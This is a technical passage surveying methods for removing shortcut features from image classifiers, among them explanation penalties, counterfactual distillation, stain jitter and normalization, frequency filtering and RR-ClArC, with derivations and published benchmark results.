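A penalty on input gradients doesn't alter the photographs, so it can't introduce fill artifacts, but a penalty on explanations from LIME or similar methods can, because those methods blank out parts of the image. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations for a ResNet-50 with eight different fill colors, and the explanations agreed with each other barely more than random ones would. A penalty on such explanations would act partly on the network's response to the fill.

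Missed shortcuts affect penalties just as much as edits. If a strong penalty drives the weight on one shortcut to zero in Alavi's logistic model, the best weights on the other features stay the same, because those features are independent of that shortcut once the label is known. The penalty therefore produces the same classifier, with the same margins, as covering the shortcut with edits. A developer who masks the weak shortcut and misses the strong one will also get a classifier that fails on the "strong only" group when using a penalty.

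A mask that covers only part of a shortcut also undermines both approaches. Suppose a patch has 100 pixels, each pixel and the core feature always match the label with equal strength, and training finds the smallest weights that fit. Training then spreads the weight evenly, giving the patch 100/101 of it, or 99 percent. If the developer masks 90 of the pixels, the other ten still get 10/11 of the weight, or 91 percent, whether the developer penalizes the masked pixels or replaces them. Making the mask slightly too large, as Nauta and colleagues did, is therefore safer.

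Penalties work better than edits when some images have no mask. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every image, so penalizing half of the images has the same effect as penalizing all of them with half the weight, and the developer can compensate by raising the weight. If the developer edits only half of the images, the shortcut still lowers the loss on the other half, and the model keeps using it unless the edited images have an overwhelming weight. Penalties on neural networks fall somewhere between these two cases, because the gradients differ from image to image.

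Masks that wrongly include the core feature harm explanation penalties much as bad edits harm training on edited inputs. Let *u* be the weight on the core feature and *v* the weight on the shortcut, with *u* + *v* = 1 so that the model fits the labels. If every mask covers the shortcut and a share *δ* of them also covers the core feature, the average penalty is proportional to *v*² + *δu*², which is lowest when *v* = *δ*/(1 + *δ*). If 11 percent of the masks are wrong, the shortcut gets about 10 percent of the weight. The damage is milder than with bad edits because a wrong mask only discourages the use of the core feature, while a bad edit trains the network to associate it with the opposite class. But a penalty strong enough to outweigh the labels also shrinks *u*, and the network loses its response to the lesion.

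## Training data with few or no counterexamples

If the shortcut agrees with the label in every training image, no method can tell from the images and labels alone which feature is the shortcut. For example, if every waterbird is over water and every landbird is over land, labeling the images by species gives the same labels as labeling them by habitat. A procedure that uses only this data therefore returns the same classifier for both tasks, and that classifier will be wrong on one of them when given a photograph of a waterbird over land.

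### Why exceptions alone don't identify the shortcut

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that this ambiguity can remain even when the two features often disagree. Their example has a binary label and two binary features:

| Features that match the label | Share of examples (%) |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75 |
| Only the first | 11.25 |
| Only the second | 21.25 |
| Neither | 3.75 |

Two different processes produce exactly these shares. In one, the first feature is the core feature and matches the label 75 percent of the time, while the second is a shortcut that matches it 80 percent of the time in one half of the data and 90 percent in the other, for an average of 85 percent. In the other process, the second feature is the core feature and matches the label 85 percent of the time throughout, while the first is a shortcut that matches it 80 percent of the time in one half and 70 percent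 in the other. Either way, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75 percent of examples. Lin and colleagues prove that any training distribution of this kind can also be explained by different core features.

The ambiguity disappears if the developer records which half each example came from, because only the core feature is equally reliable in both. Lin and colleagues tested this on colored digits, using one version where shape is the core feature and another where color is. Ordinary training reached 14.5 percent test accuracy on the first version and 80.1 percent on the second. EIIL, which infers the halves using a first, biased classifier, showed the reverse pattern, with 67.2 and 17.8 percent. Invariant risk minimization, which favors features with a stable relation to the label, used the true halves and did well on both versions, with 66.4 and 84.7 percent.

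Recording the source of each image helps only if the correlation differs between sources. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), recovering the core features is statistically impossible when the sources differ too little. If the confounding is perfect in every source, the correlation doesn't differ between them at all.

Developers who know the shortcut already have the missing information, but they also need a method that can convey it to the network.

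### What group labels, masks and edits convey

Under perfect confounding, the shortcut label is a copy of the class label, so it adds no information. A classifier that uses only the shortcut fits both remaining groups perfectly, and so does one that uses only the core feature, so no weighting of the groups can favor the core feature. Group DRO then only balances the two classes. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves no images, because the smallest groups are empty, and DFR has no balanced set on which to retrain the last layer.

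Groups can also be empty by chance when there are several shortcuts. In the cat and dog experiment by Alavi, each of four shortcuts matched the label 95 percent of the time in 8,000 training images. The expected number of images in which all four contradict the label is 8,000 × 0.05⁴, or 0.05. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4 percent for group DRO, 43.6 percent for DFR and 71.3 percent for a procedure that selected and checked exact edits.

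A mask distinguishes the shortcut from the intended feature by their positions in the image, which works even if both always indicate the same label. A valid edit creates the missing counterexample, such as a cancer beside a patch, with the correct label.

Neither remedy works if the core feature also lies inside the mask. In the linear model with score *uc* + *vs*, the penalty is then proportional to *u*² + *v*². With *u* + *v* = 1, it is lowest at *u* = *v* = ½, the same even split that weight decay alone gives. Replacing the region is worse, because both features then come from another image and the best prediction is the frequency of each class. If something outside the mask also predicts the label, such as a ruler beside the lesion, the network will learn that instead. An edit can still work if it changes the shortcut without disturbing the core feature in the same pixels, but a mask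 alone isn't enough to make such an edit.

### The minimum for each method

| Method | Least that the images must contain | Source of the outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training examples in every group | A shortcut label for each training image |
| Balancing by discarding images | Training examples in every group, since the smallest sets the size of the rest | A shortcut label for each training image |
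| DFR | Examples in every group, but only in the small set for the last layer | A shortcut label for each image in that set |
| Concept projection or concept penalty | One class with and without the shortcut | Shortcut labels for a representative subset |
| Explanation penalty on pixels | No counterexamples, but a core feature outside the mask | Masks |
| Region replacement or pasting | No counterexamples, but a core feature that survives the edit | Masks or another editing tool |
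| Several differing classifiers | Unlabeled images in which the features disagree | A few labels, or a person who inspects the classifiers |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | No counterexamples, but enough variety to train an image generator | A teacher who can classify the generated images |

The two concept methods act on an internal direction that represents the shortcut. They need at least one class that contains images both with and without the shortcut. The lesion images meet this requirement because benign lesions appear both with and without a patch. Delzer and Bender note that the original experiments with these methods also had one completely empty group. Under perfect confounding, no class contains both kinds of image, and a direction computed across classes would mix the shortcut with the core feature.

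These minimums cover training but not the choice of settings.

### Why confounded validation data misleads

Suppose the shortcut matches the label in 98 percent of both the training and the validation images. A classifier that uses only the shortcut has a validation accuracy of 98 percent, while one that is right 90 percent of the time in every group has 90 percent. A developer who chooses between them by validation accuracy will pick the one that uses the shortcut, and a developer who tunes a penalty this way will tend to set it too low.

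In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem on real chest X-rays. They selected training and validation images so that every image of an enlarged heart was exposed front to back and every normal image back to front. A pretrained ResNet-18 was 97.9 percent accurate on the 48 validation images but only 39.6 percent accurate on 53 test images with the opposite pairing. A classifier that used only the direction of the exposure would have been wrong on all 53, so the network had learned something about hearts too, but much less than its validation score suggested.

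### Training several classifiers and choosing one

Another approach is to find several rules that fit the training data and let someone choose among them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes DivDis, which trains one network with two or more output layers, or heads. Every head must fit the labeled training images, but the heads must differ in their predictions on unlabeled images from the setting where the model will be used.

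In their example, all the labeled cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. Two heads that agree on these pictures may disagree about a cow in the desert, because one has learned the animal and the other the background. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, since one head could give the opposite of the other's answer while using the same feature. Lee and colleagues instead make the heads' predictions close to statistically independent. For each pair of heads, they minimize the mutual information

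Σ P(*ŷ*₁, *ŷ*₂) log [P(*ŷ*₁, *ŷ*₂) / (P(*ŷ*₁) P(*ŷ*₂))]

where *ŷ*₁ and *ŷ*₂ are the two heads' predictions on the unlabeled images and the sum runs over all pairs of predictions. Another term keeps each head from assigning nearly all of those images to one class. A training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one.

In the second stage, the program finds the unlabeled images on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the program selects the head that classifies those most accurately. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default, though one was sometimes enough. When the shortcut matched every training label, DivDis with four labels outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. A person can also choose a head without new labels by comparing maps of the image regions that each head uses. This could be quick for a known shortcut, because the developer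 only has to reject the head that uses the patch.

The method needs unlabeled images in which the confounding is not perfect. Otherwise, the animal rule and the background rule give the same answer on every image, and the independence term can't separate the two. For the lesion task, a clinic would need photographs of cancers beside patches, but nobody would have to identify those photographs in advance.

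An earlier approach avoids this requirement by training several models whose input gradients point in different directions at the training images. Like the explanation penalty, it controls the models only near those images. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that methods based on differing predictions, such as DivDis, do much better when the shortcut always or almost always matches the label.

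### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses a classifier's mistakes to create the missing examples. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method. A counterfactual here is an altered image that changes the classifier's answer while differing as little as possible from the original. The version that Delzer and Bender tested works as follows:

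1. Train a classifier, the "student", on the confounded images in the ordinary way, and train a diffusion model on the same images.
2. For each image, use the diffusion model to make counterfactuals that change the student's answer. The program steers each one toward a single visible change and prevents later ones from repeating it.
3. Ask a "teacher", either a human expert or another model, which class each altered image now belongs to.
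4. If the teacher says that the class has not changed, add the altered image to the dataset with its original label. If the teacher agrees with the student, discard the image.
5. Retrain the student on the enlarged dataset, and repeat the process if necessary.

Suppose a student has learned to recognize smiles by an opaque watermark. Starting from an unsmiling face, the program may darken the watermark and leave the mouth alone. The student then classifies the face as smiling and the teacher classifies it as not smiling, so the program adds it to the dataset, where unsmiling faces with opaque watermarks were rare. The program discards a counterfactual that really adds a smile because it would usually join a large group and make the imbalance worse.

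The teacher supplies information that perfectly confounded data lacks. According to Delzer and Bender, the method corrected models in the 2023 experiments even when the minority groups were empty. Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, because the student's errors reveal it.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* proposes using "feedback accuracy", the share of counterfactuals on which teacher and student agree that the class has changed, to choose when to stop training. This requires no group labels, but if the generator can't depict a shortcut, its images won't reveal the student's reliance on it, and feedback accuracy can still be high.

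A teacher's mistakes can also do harm. If the teacher misses that a counterfactual has changed the true class, the image enters the dataset with the wrong label, like the bad edits that Alavi analyzed. The 2023 paper argues that CFKD tolerates such mistakes about as well as ordinary supervised training does, but Alavi's results suggest that they can do more damage when another shortcut remains in the data.

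### Eight images per minority group

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other corrections on small, strongly confounded datasets. They used five tasks:

- In Squares, the network judges the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- In Smiling, it recognizes smiles in CelebA portraits, and the shortcut is the opacity of an added watermark.
- In Blond, it recognizes blond hair in CelebA portraits, and the shortcut is gender.
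- In Camelyon17, it detects breast cancer metastases in tissue images, and the shortcut is the color cast of the hospital.
- In Follicles, it classifies the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the shortcut is their size.

The first four tasks have two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label 98 percent of the time in both classes, which leaves two minority groups of eight training images each. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two shortcut values and the other is split 98 to 2, which leaves one minority group of eight training images. The Follicles task has its natural proportions, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

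Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from random weights on each dataset and applied every correction to that network. Besides DFR and Group DRO, they tested two concept methods. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the network's internal representation, and RR-ClArC penalizes the network's sensitivity to changes along that direction. All four methods were given the true shortcut labels in the results below.

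| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
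| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
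| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

*Each cell gives average group accuracy / worst-group accuracy in percent.*

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, and RR-ClArC on two. Averaged over all nine, the scores were 64.7 percent without correction, 68.8 for DFR, 71.3 for Group DRO, 75.2 for P-ClArC, 78.9 for RR-ClArC and 84.1 for CFKD. CFKD's lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it averaged 63.4 percent to RR-ClArC's 60.5 and was best on only four datasets.

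Both leading methods failed on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, though RR-ClArC failed only partially. CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. RR-ClArC slightly lowered average accuracy but raised worst-group accuracy to 54.9 percent. Delzer and Bender suspect that the generated images caused CFKD's failure. The images looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether an altered tissue sample still showed cancer. A hospital could ask a pathologist to judge, but the pathologist would have to inspect many synthetic slides.

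### How fair the comparison is

CFKD's teacher was a network trained on an unconfounded version of each dataset, with equal numbers of images in every group, so it had learned from counterexamples that the other methods lacked. A developer who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. Delzer and Bender use this teacher as a substitute for a human expert, which is reasonable for smiles or hair color. However, the results then show how well CFKD transfers an expert's knowledge, not how well it uses the data available to the other methods.

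The program made four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, so the teacher had to answer about 4,000 questions for a dataset of 1,000 images. The other methods needed at most one shortcut label per image.

DFR was at a disadvantage because it reused training images. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining the last layer on separate data, but Delzer and Bender wanted every method to start with the same images. On most datasets, DFR therefore had 32 images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly before the correction. The loss was already close to zero, so retraining changed little. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, and the network initially classified 81.6 percent of them correctly. DFR had the second-highest average accuracy and the highest worst-group accuracy on this dataset.

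The shortage of fresh images explains DFR's 52.1 percent on symmetric Squares better than Delzer and Bender's further suggestion that retraining only the last layer is too limited for simple features such as those in Squares. In their own results, CFKD also retrained only the last layer of the same network and reached 94.5 percent, so the network's features were evidently good enough.

Group DRO is normally used from the start of training, but here it was applied to a fully trained network. On seven of the nine datasets, that network already classified every training image correctly, so its losses were small, which makes group weights ineffective. Strong weight decay helped somewhat, and training often took several hundred epochs. The study doesn't show how well Group DRO would have worked from the start of training, or with a pretrained network.

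The validation sets were too small to choose settings reliably for the four methods that used shortcut labels. With two images in a minority group, its measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A network that is right 60 percent of the time in such a group has a 36 percent chance of getting both images right, so in a large search over settings, some poor networks will look perfect by luck. This most affects methods with many settings, and RR-ClArC has the most of the four. CFKD avoided the problem by using feedback accuracy, which drew on the teacher's answers. But it ran for only one round with nearly default settings, so a thorough search might have improved it.

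The results are noisy. Delzer and Bender repeated some experiments with shortcut labels obtained by clustering attribution maps. On symmetric Squares, only about three of these 1,000 labels were wrong, yet RR-ClArC's average group accuracy rose from 79.6 to 86.8 percent and its worst-group accuracy from 53.6 to 75.2 percent. Differences of several points between methods therefore mean little, especially since each dataset had only one starting network. CFKD's 33-point lead over Group DRO on symmetric Squares is too large to attribute to this noise, but much of it may come from the teacher.

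Bender led the development of CFKD, and Delzer co-authored a later paper on it, so this study is not an independent test of the method. It also does not test a pixel penalty or a simple edit. In Smiling, the watermark is always in the lower right corner, so a developer could mask or replace that corner without a diffusion model. The study does not show whether CFKD would have been better than doing that.

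### How far 50 added images repair a network

The eight natural counterexamples in these minority groups did not stop the networks from learning the shortcuts, but a few well-chosen counterexamples can repair a network afterward. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 already trained to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. They continued its training with a faint 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of every automobile image and no other image.

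Training on images with the square made the network rely on it. Adding the square to 9,000 test images of other objects changed 1.2 percent of predictions before this training and 33.5 percent afterward. The network also recognized only 48.3 percent of automobiles without a square.

For the repair, they added 10, 50 or 200 images and trained for five more epochs. About half the images showed other objects with the square, correctly labeled, and the rest showed automobiles without it. A control used the same images without the squares.

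| Added images | Predictions changed by the square, after repair (%) | After the control (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 24.8 |
| 200 | 5.8 | 25.7 |

With 50 added images, about 25 of them with a square, the repair removed 72 percent of the excess reliance on the square and raised accuracy on automobiles to 80.5 percent. In the control, adding more images without the square made no difference, so the gain from 10 to 200 images came from the marked counterexamples. The control still removed more than a quarter of the excess, probably because each epoch of the repair also included 5,000 ordinary training images.

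This case was favorable because the network had learned to recognize automobiles before the shortcut appeared, so the repair only had to restore that skill. A network trained on confounded images from the start may never learn the core feature. In Alavi's results, for example, retraining only the last layer on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7 percent for a pretrained network on bird photographs, but 19.0 percent for a network trained from scratch on confounded cats and dogs.

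Zhang and colleagues also made their counterexamples by exact edits, since they could paste the same square into any photograph. A hospital that wanted 25 images of cancers beside colored patches would have to find them or paste in the patches convincingly. It would also need more such images to check the repair, because performance on 50 training images doesn't show how the network handles a new patient.

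## Shortcuts in color, texture and frequency

Some shortcuts have no outline to cut along, unlike a square that a program pastes into a photograph. In Camelyon17, tissue images from one hospital have a pink cast, while those from another are more purple. Delzer and Bender explain that such a cast could become a shortcut if one hospital mainly screens healthy people and the other mainly treats cancer patients, because an image's color would then predict its diagnosis.

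The dye hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and the dye eosin turns most other tissue pink. The exact shades depend on the laboratory's chemicals, the thickness of its tissue slices and its scanner. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, tested 20 networks pretrained on huge collections of tissue images and found that technical differences between medical centers still affected all of them.

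### Why a pixel mask fails

A color cast affects every pixel, so a mask marking its location is 1 everywhere. Replacing the masked region would replace the whole image, and an input-gradient penalty on every pixel can even favor the shortcut.

Suppose that half of an image's *N* pixels show nuclei and half show other tissue. The core feature is the difference between the average shades of the two halves, and the shortcut is a color cast, measured by the average shade of the whole image. Both equal the label, +1 or −1, in every training image. If the model gives them weights *u* and *v*, its derivative is (*v* + 2*u*)/*N* for each nucleus pixel and (*v* − 2*u*)/*N* for each other pixel. The squares add up to (4*u*² + *v*²)/*N*. With *u* + *v* = 1, this sum is lowest at *u* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.8, so penalizing it pushes the model toward the shortcut.

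Unlike variation in the tissue, a uniform color cast shifts all pixels by the same amount, so it changes the average shade but not the difference between nuclei and their surroundings.

Texture has the same problem, because an animal's fur covers the pixels that also show its shape. Frequency does too, because each frequency is a wave that extends over the whole image. The discrete cosine transform represents an image as a sum of these waves, from gradual shading (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). After the transform, each number describes one wave instead of one pixel, so a developer can mask a frequency band. Noise, replacement and gradient penalties then work as they do for a patch, provided that the classifier doesn't need the same waves to recognize the core feature.

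### Changing or standardizing the color

Color jitter varies the color at random during training. For tissue images, a program can vary each dye separately:

1. Convert the brightness *I* of each color channel to optical density, −log(*I*/*I*₀), where *I*₀ is the brightness without tissue. The optical densities of the two dyes add up.
2. Calculate how much of each dye every pixel contains, given the dyes' colors.
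3. Multiply the amounts of each dye by a random factor near 1 and add a small random offset, using the same two numbers for the whole image.
4. Recombine the dyes and convert the result back to an ordinary image.

Jitter has to be wide enough to hide the difference in shade between the hospitals. If their average shades differ by Δ and the jitter has a standard deviation of Δ/2, a threshold halfway between the two averages still identifies the hospital 84 percent of the time.

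Converting the images to gray removes hue, but a darker stain still gives a darker gray, and the nuclei lose the color that distinguishes them from pink tissue.

Stain normalization adjusts every image to match the colors of a reference image. Macenko's method estimates the two dye colors from the image, calculates the amount of each dye, and redraws the image with the reference's dye colors. Vahadane's method does the same but separates the dyes in a more elaborate way, while Reinhard's method only matches the image's overall color statistics to those of the reference. The clinic also has to normalize new images, whereas jitter is needed only in training.

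Separating the dyes is harder when their colors are similar. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) reports that the angle between the two dyes' color vectors ranges from 5.1 to 23.6 degrees within one collection. Noise in the estimated dye amounts scales with 1/sin of this angle, which is about 11 at the smallest angle and 2.5 at the largest.

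Hua and Zhou (2026) compared these treatments on images of mouth tissue in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*. They recolored one public collection to imitate images from five laboratories and tested each network on the imitated laboratory's images that were left out of its training.

| Color treatment | Area under the ROC curve (%) |
|---|---|
| Jitter | 89.4 |
| Jitter, four times as strong | 89.4 |
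| Reinhard normalization | 88.3 |
| Macenko normalization | 86.5 |
| Vahadane normalization | 82.7 |
| SICA, which adds a consistency loss to jitter | 90.6 |
| Color statistics alone, without a network | 72.5 |

The last row helps explain the downside of normalization. A simple classifier that used only color statistics did much better than chance, because cancerous tissue tends to take up more hematoxylin. Converting every image to one palette removes some of this signal along with the color differences between laboratories.

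The comparison probably favors jitter, since Hua and Zhou created their simulated laboratories by recoloring the dyes separately, as jitter does. They spread the classes evenly across the laboratories, so color varied but was not a shortcut. Their own method, SICA, trains the network to give two recolored copies of an image similar representations and predictions, and includes two other measures. Its lead over plain jitter was not statistically significant. On real images from other institutions, the score fell to 58.0 percent for jitter and 50.2 percent for SICA. Hua and Zhou attribute the drop mainly to a difference in magnification.

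Normalization can also leave hospital differences in place. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* found that pretrained networks' features still contained distinct hospital signatures after normalization. *SemaNorm* (2026) found that conventional normalization noticeably shifted the features even of networks robust to staining, so it may change more than color.

Another option is to photograph the same tissue under different conditions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used a public collection of the same tissue stained with 13 protocols and imaged on seven scanners. Its method, SPECTRA, trains the network to match a small tile of tissue to its counterpart among 900 tiles with a different stain or scanner. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the network cannot find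 the match by its color cast.

SPECTRA raised the "robustness index" of all seven networks tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. Kömen and colleagues introduced this index, which counts two kinds of neighbors that an image has in feature space, those of the same class from another hospital and those of another class from the same hospital. It is the share of these neighbors that are of the first kind. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the same index determined when to stop training. But the networks also became better at matching tissue across stains and scanners they had not trained on, and their accuracy at classifying tissue by its nearest neighbors changed by at most half a point.

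### Replacing texture and filtering frequencies

Style transfer replaces a training image's texture with that of a randomly chosen picture but keeps the image's layout and label. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025), every network trained on restyled street scenes relied more on shape than the network trained on the originals.

Researchers disagree about how much ordinary networks depend on texture. In an influential experiment, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the networks tended to classify them by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the transferred textures also contained color and pieces of outline, so they suppressed one property at a time instead. A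 ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28 percent when they cut each image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape.

The same objection applies to style transfer, which can change color and outlines along with texture. A smoothing filter is more selective. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but spares strong edges, kept 52 percent of the texture and 80 percent of the shape information. Ordinary blurring kept 35 and 66 percent, respectively.

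Neither remedy suits a task in which texture is the core feature. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images relied more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did, and that networks for medical images relied more on color.

For some of these tasks, the shortcut lies in the low frequencies. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tissue, textiles, terrain and other images in which fine patterns determine the class. They applied the cosine transform to each color channel, set the lowest frequencies to zero and converted the result back to an image. They then trained a new network on the filtered images and tested it on images filtered the same way. The lowest frequency is the channel's average, so this filter also removes a uniform color cast.

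Filtering raised accuracy by up to 10 percent on test images like the training images, which suggests that the networks had been using shading and camera effects instead of better features. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the gain was only 0.6 percent. Accuracy on images with artificial fog rose by up to 40 percent, but part of that gain may come from the filter removing the fog, which consists mostly of low frequencies. In a more realistic test on photographs with unfamiliar kinds of background, accuracy rose by 8 and 4 percent in two experiments.

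Filtering out the low frequencies makes the network depend more on fine detail, which blur damages. So when Şirin and colleagues blurred the test images, the filtering sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

If the low frequencies also carry useful information, a developer can replace them instead of deleting them. Each training image keeps its label and its other frequencies but receives the low frequencies of a randomly chosen image of any class. Like region replacement, this breaks the link between the replaced content and the label, including any legitimate part of that link. A network trained this way can process unfiltered images in the clinic.

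People can't easily see which frequencies a network uses. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) searches for these frequencies by testing random combinations, keeping those that give the lowest loss for a class, and dividing them further.

### Penalizing the response to a transformation

A penalty can control the same changes without showing the network altered images. Let *T*(*x*, *t*) be the image *x* after a transformation of strength *t*, with *T*(*x*, 0) = *x*. As *t* increases from zero, the pixels begin to move in the direction

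*d*(*x*) = ∂*T*(*x*, *t*)/∂*t* at *t* = 0

which is called the tangent vector. Simard and colleagues proposed in 1991 to penalize the derivative of the output along this direction:

*D*² = (Σᵢ *d*ᵢ(*x*) ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ)²

This method is called tangent propagation. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) describes how to compute *D* by passing the tangent vector through a linearized copy of the network.

For a uniform color cast, every *d*ᵢ is 1. In the nuclei example, the contributions of the core feature cancel and the penalty is exactly *v*². Training then drives *v* to zero and *u* to 1, whereas the full mask led to *v* = 0.8. The network should use contrasts between pixels here, although inside a masked patch they let it use the shortcut without being penalized.

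The link between noise and penalties also survives without a mask. Suppose that training applies the transformation with a random strength *t*, which has mean zero and a small variance τ². The output is then approximately

*f*(*T*(*x*, *t*)) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *tD* + ½*t*²*E*

where *E* is the second derivative of the output with respect to *t*. Averaging the squared error over *t*, as Bishop did for pixel noise, gives approximately

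(*f*(*x*) − *y*)² + τ²*D*² + τ²(*f*(*x*) − *y*)*E*

By Bishop's argument, the last term has no effect at the minimum to this order. Small random transformations therefore act like tangent propagation with weight τ². Region noise is the special case where each transformation changes one masked pixel. Jittering a factor and an offset for each of two dyes gives four tangent vectors, and the penalty is the sum of their terms.

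A consistency loss gives this penalty more directly, because the average of (*f*(*T*(*x*, *t*)) − *f*(*x*))² is approximately τ²*D*², with no label term to remove. *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) derives this relation for general transformations, and *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) obtains tangent propagation as a special case of a wider theory. For a linear model with squared error, *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (2022) shows that unlimited augmentation is exactly equivalent to an explicit penalty.

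In a nonlinear network, tangent propagation, like any other gradient penalty, constrains the network only near the inputs where it is applied, so it may not cover a change as large as pink to purple. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) partly addresses this by also penalizing the derivative at transformed inputs. Tangent propagation needs no shortcut labels or counterexamples, but the developer has to write the transformation as a formula and compute its derivative, while jitter needs only a program that performs the transformation.

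### Estimating the direction from labeled images

Many shortcuts have no convenient formula. RR-ClArC, which Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) introduced in *From Hope to Safety*, estimates a direction from examples instead. It splits a trained network at one layer, so that *a*(*x*) is the list of activations there and *g* is the rest of the network. Each image in a representative set has a shortcut label *s*, 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 if it is absent. The concept direction is

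*h* = Σ (*a*(*x*) − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*)

where the bars denote averages over the set. An activation that tends to be higher when the shortcut is present gets a positive entry. The developer then trains the later layers further, adding to the usual loss

λ(∇ₐ *g*(*a*(*x*)) · *h*)²

The earlier layers have to stay frozen, because otherwise the shortcut's direction could change during training.

This penalty has the same form as tangent propagation, but it acts on activations instead of pixels. If a small change in stain moves the activations along *h*, the derivative of the output along *h* is the derivative with respect to the stain. RR-ClArC differs mainly in estimating the direction from images and using the same one for every image. If the rest of the network is a single linear layer, its gradient is the same everywhere, so the penalty also covers large changes along *h*.

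Dreyer and colleagues tested two shortcuts that cover the whole image. In hand X-rays, where the task is to estimate a child's age group, they brightened images of one class. In photographs of skin lesions, they hid a nearly invisible message in the lowest two or three bits of the pixel values in images of one class. They compared RR-ClArC with the penalty of Ross and colleagues, using a mask that covered the full image.

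| Shortcut and network | Ordinary training | Pixel penalty | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Brightness, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Brightness, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| Hidden bits, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| Hidden bits, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
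| Hidden bits, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

*Each cell gives accuracy in percent on clean test images / on test images that all contain the shortcut.*

The pixel penalty helped little with brightness, as the example with nuclei would suggest, while RR-ClArC gained at least 26 points with each network. RR-ClArC added about 20 percent to the training time of VGG-16, compared with 73 percent for the pixel penalty. However, it lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 5.5 points, probably because the shortcut's direction overlapped with useful features. A developer who knew about the hidden-bit shortcut could have randomized the lowest bits of every image, but Dreyer and colleagues did not test this.

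RR-ClArC can also act on one class at a time. Dreyer and colleagues used it to train a network to ignore a printed timestamp when recognizing a fish, without reducing its accuracy on related classes such as digital clocks.

### When the direction is wrong

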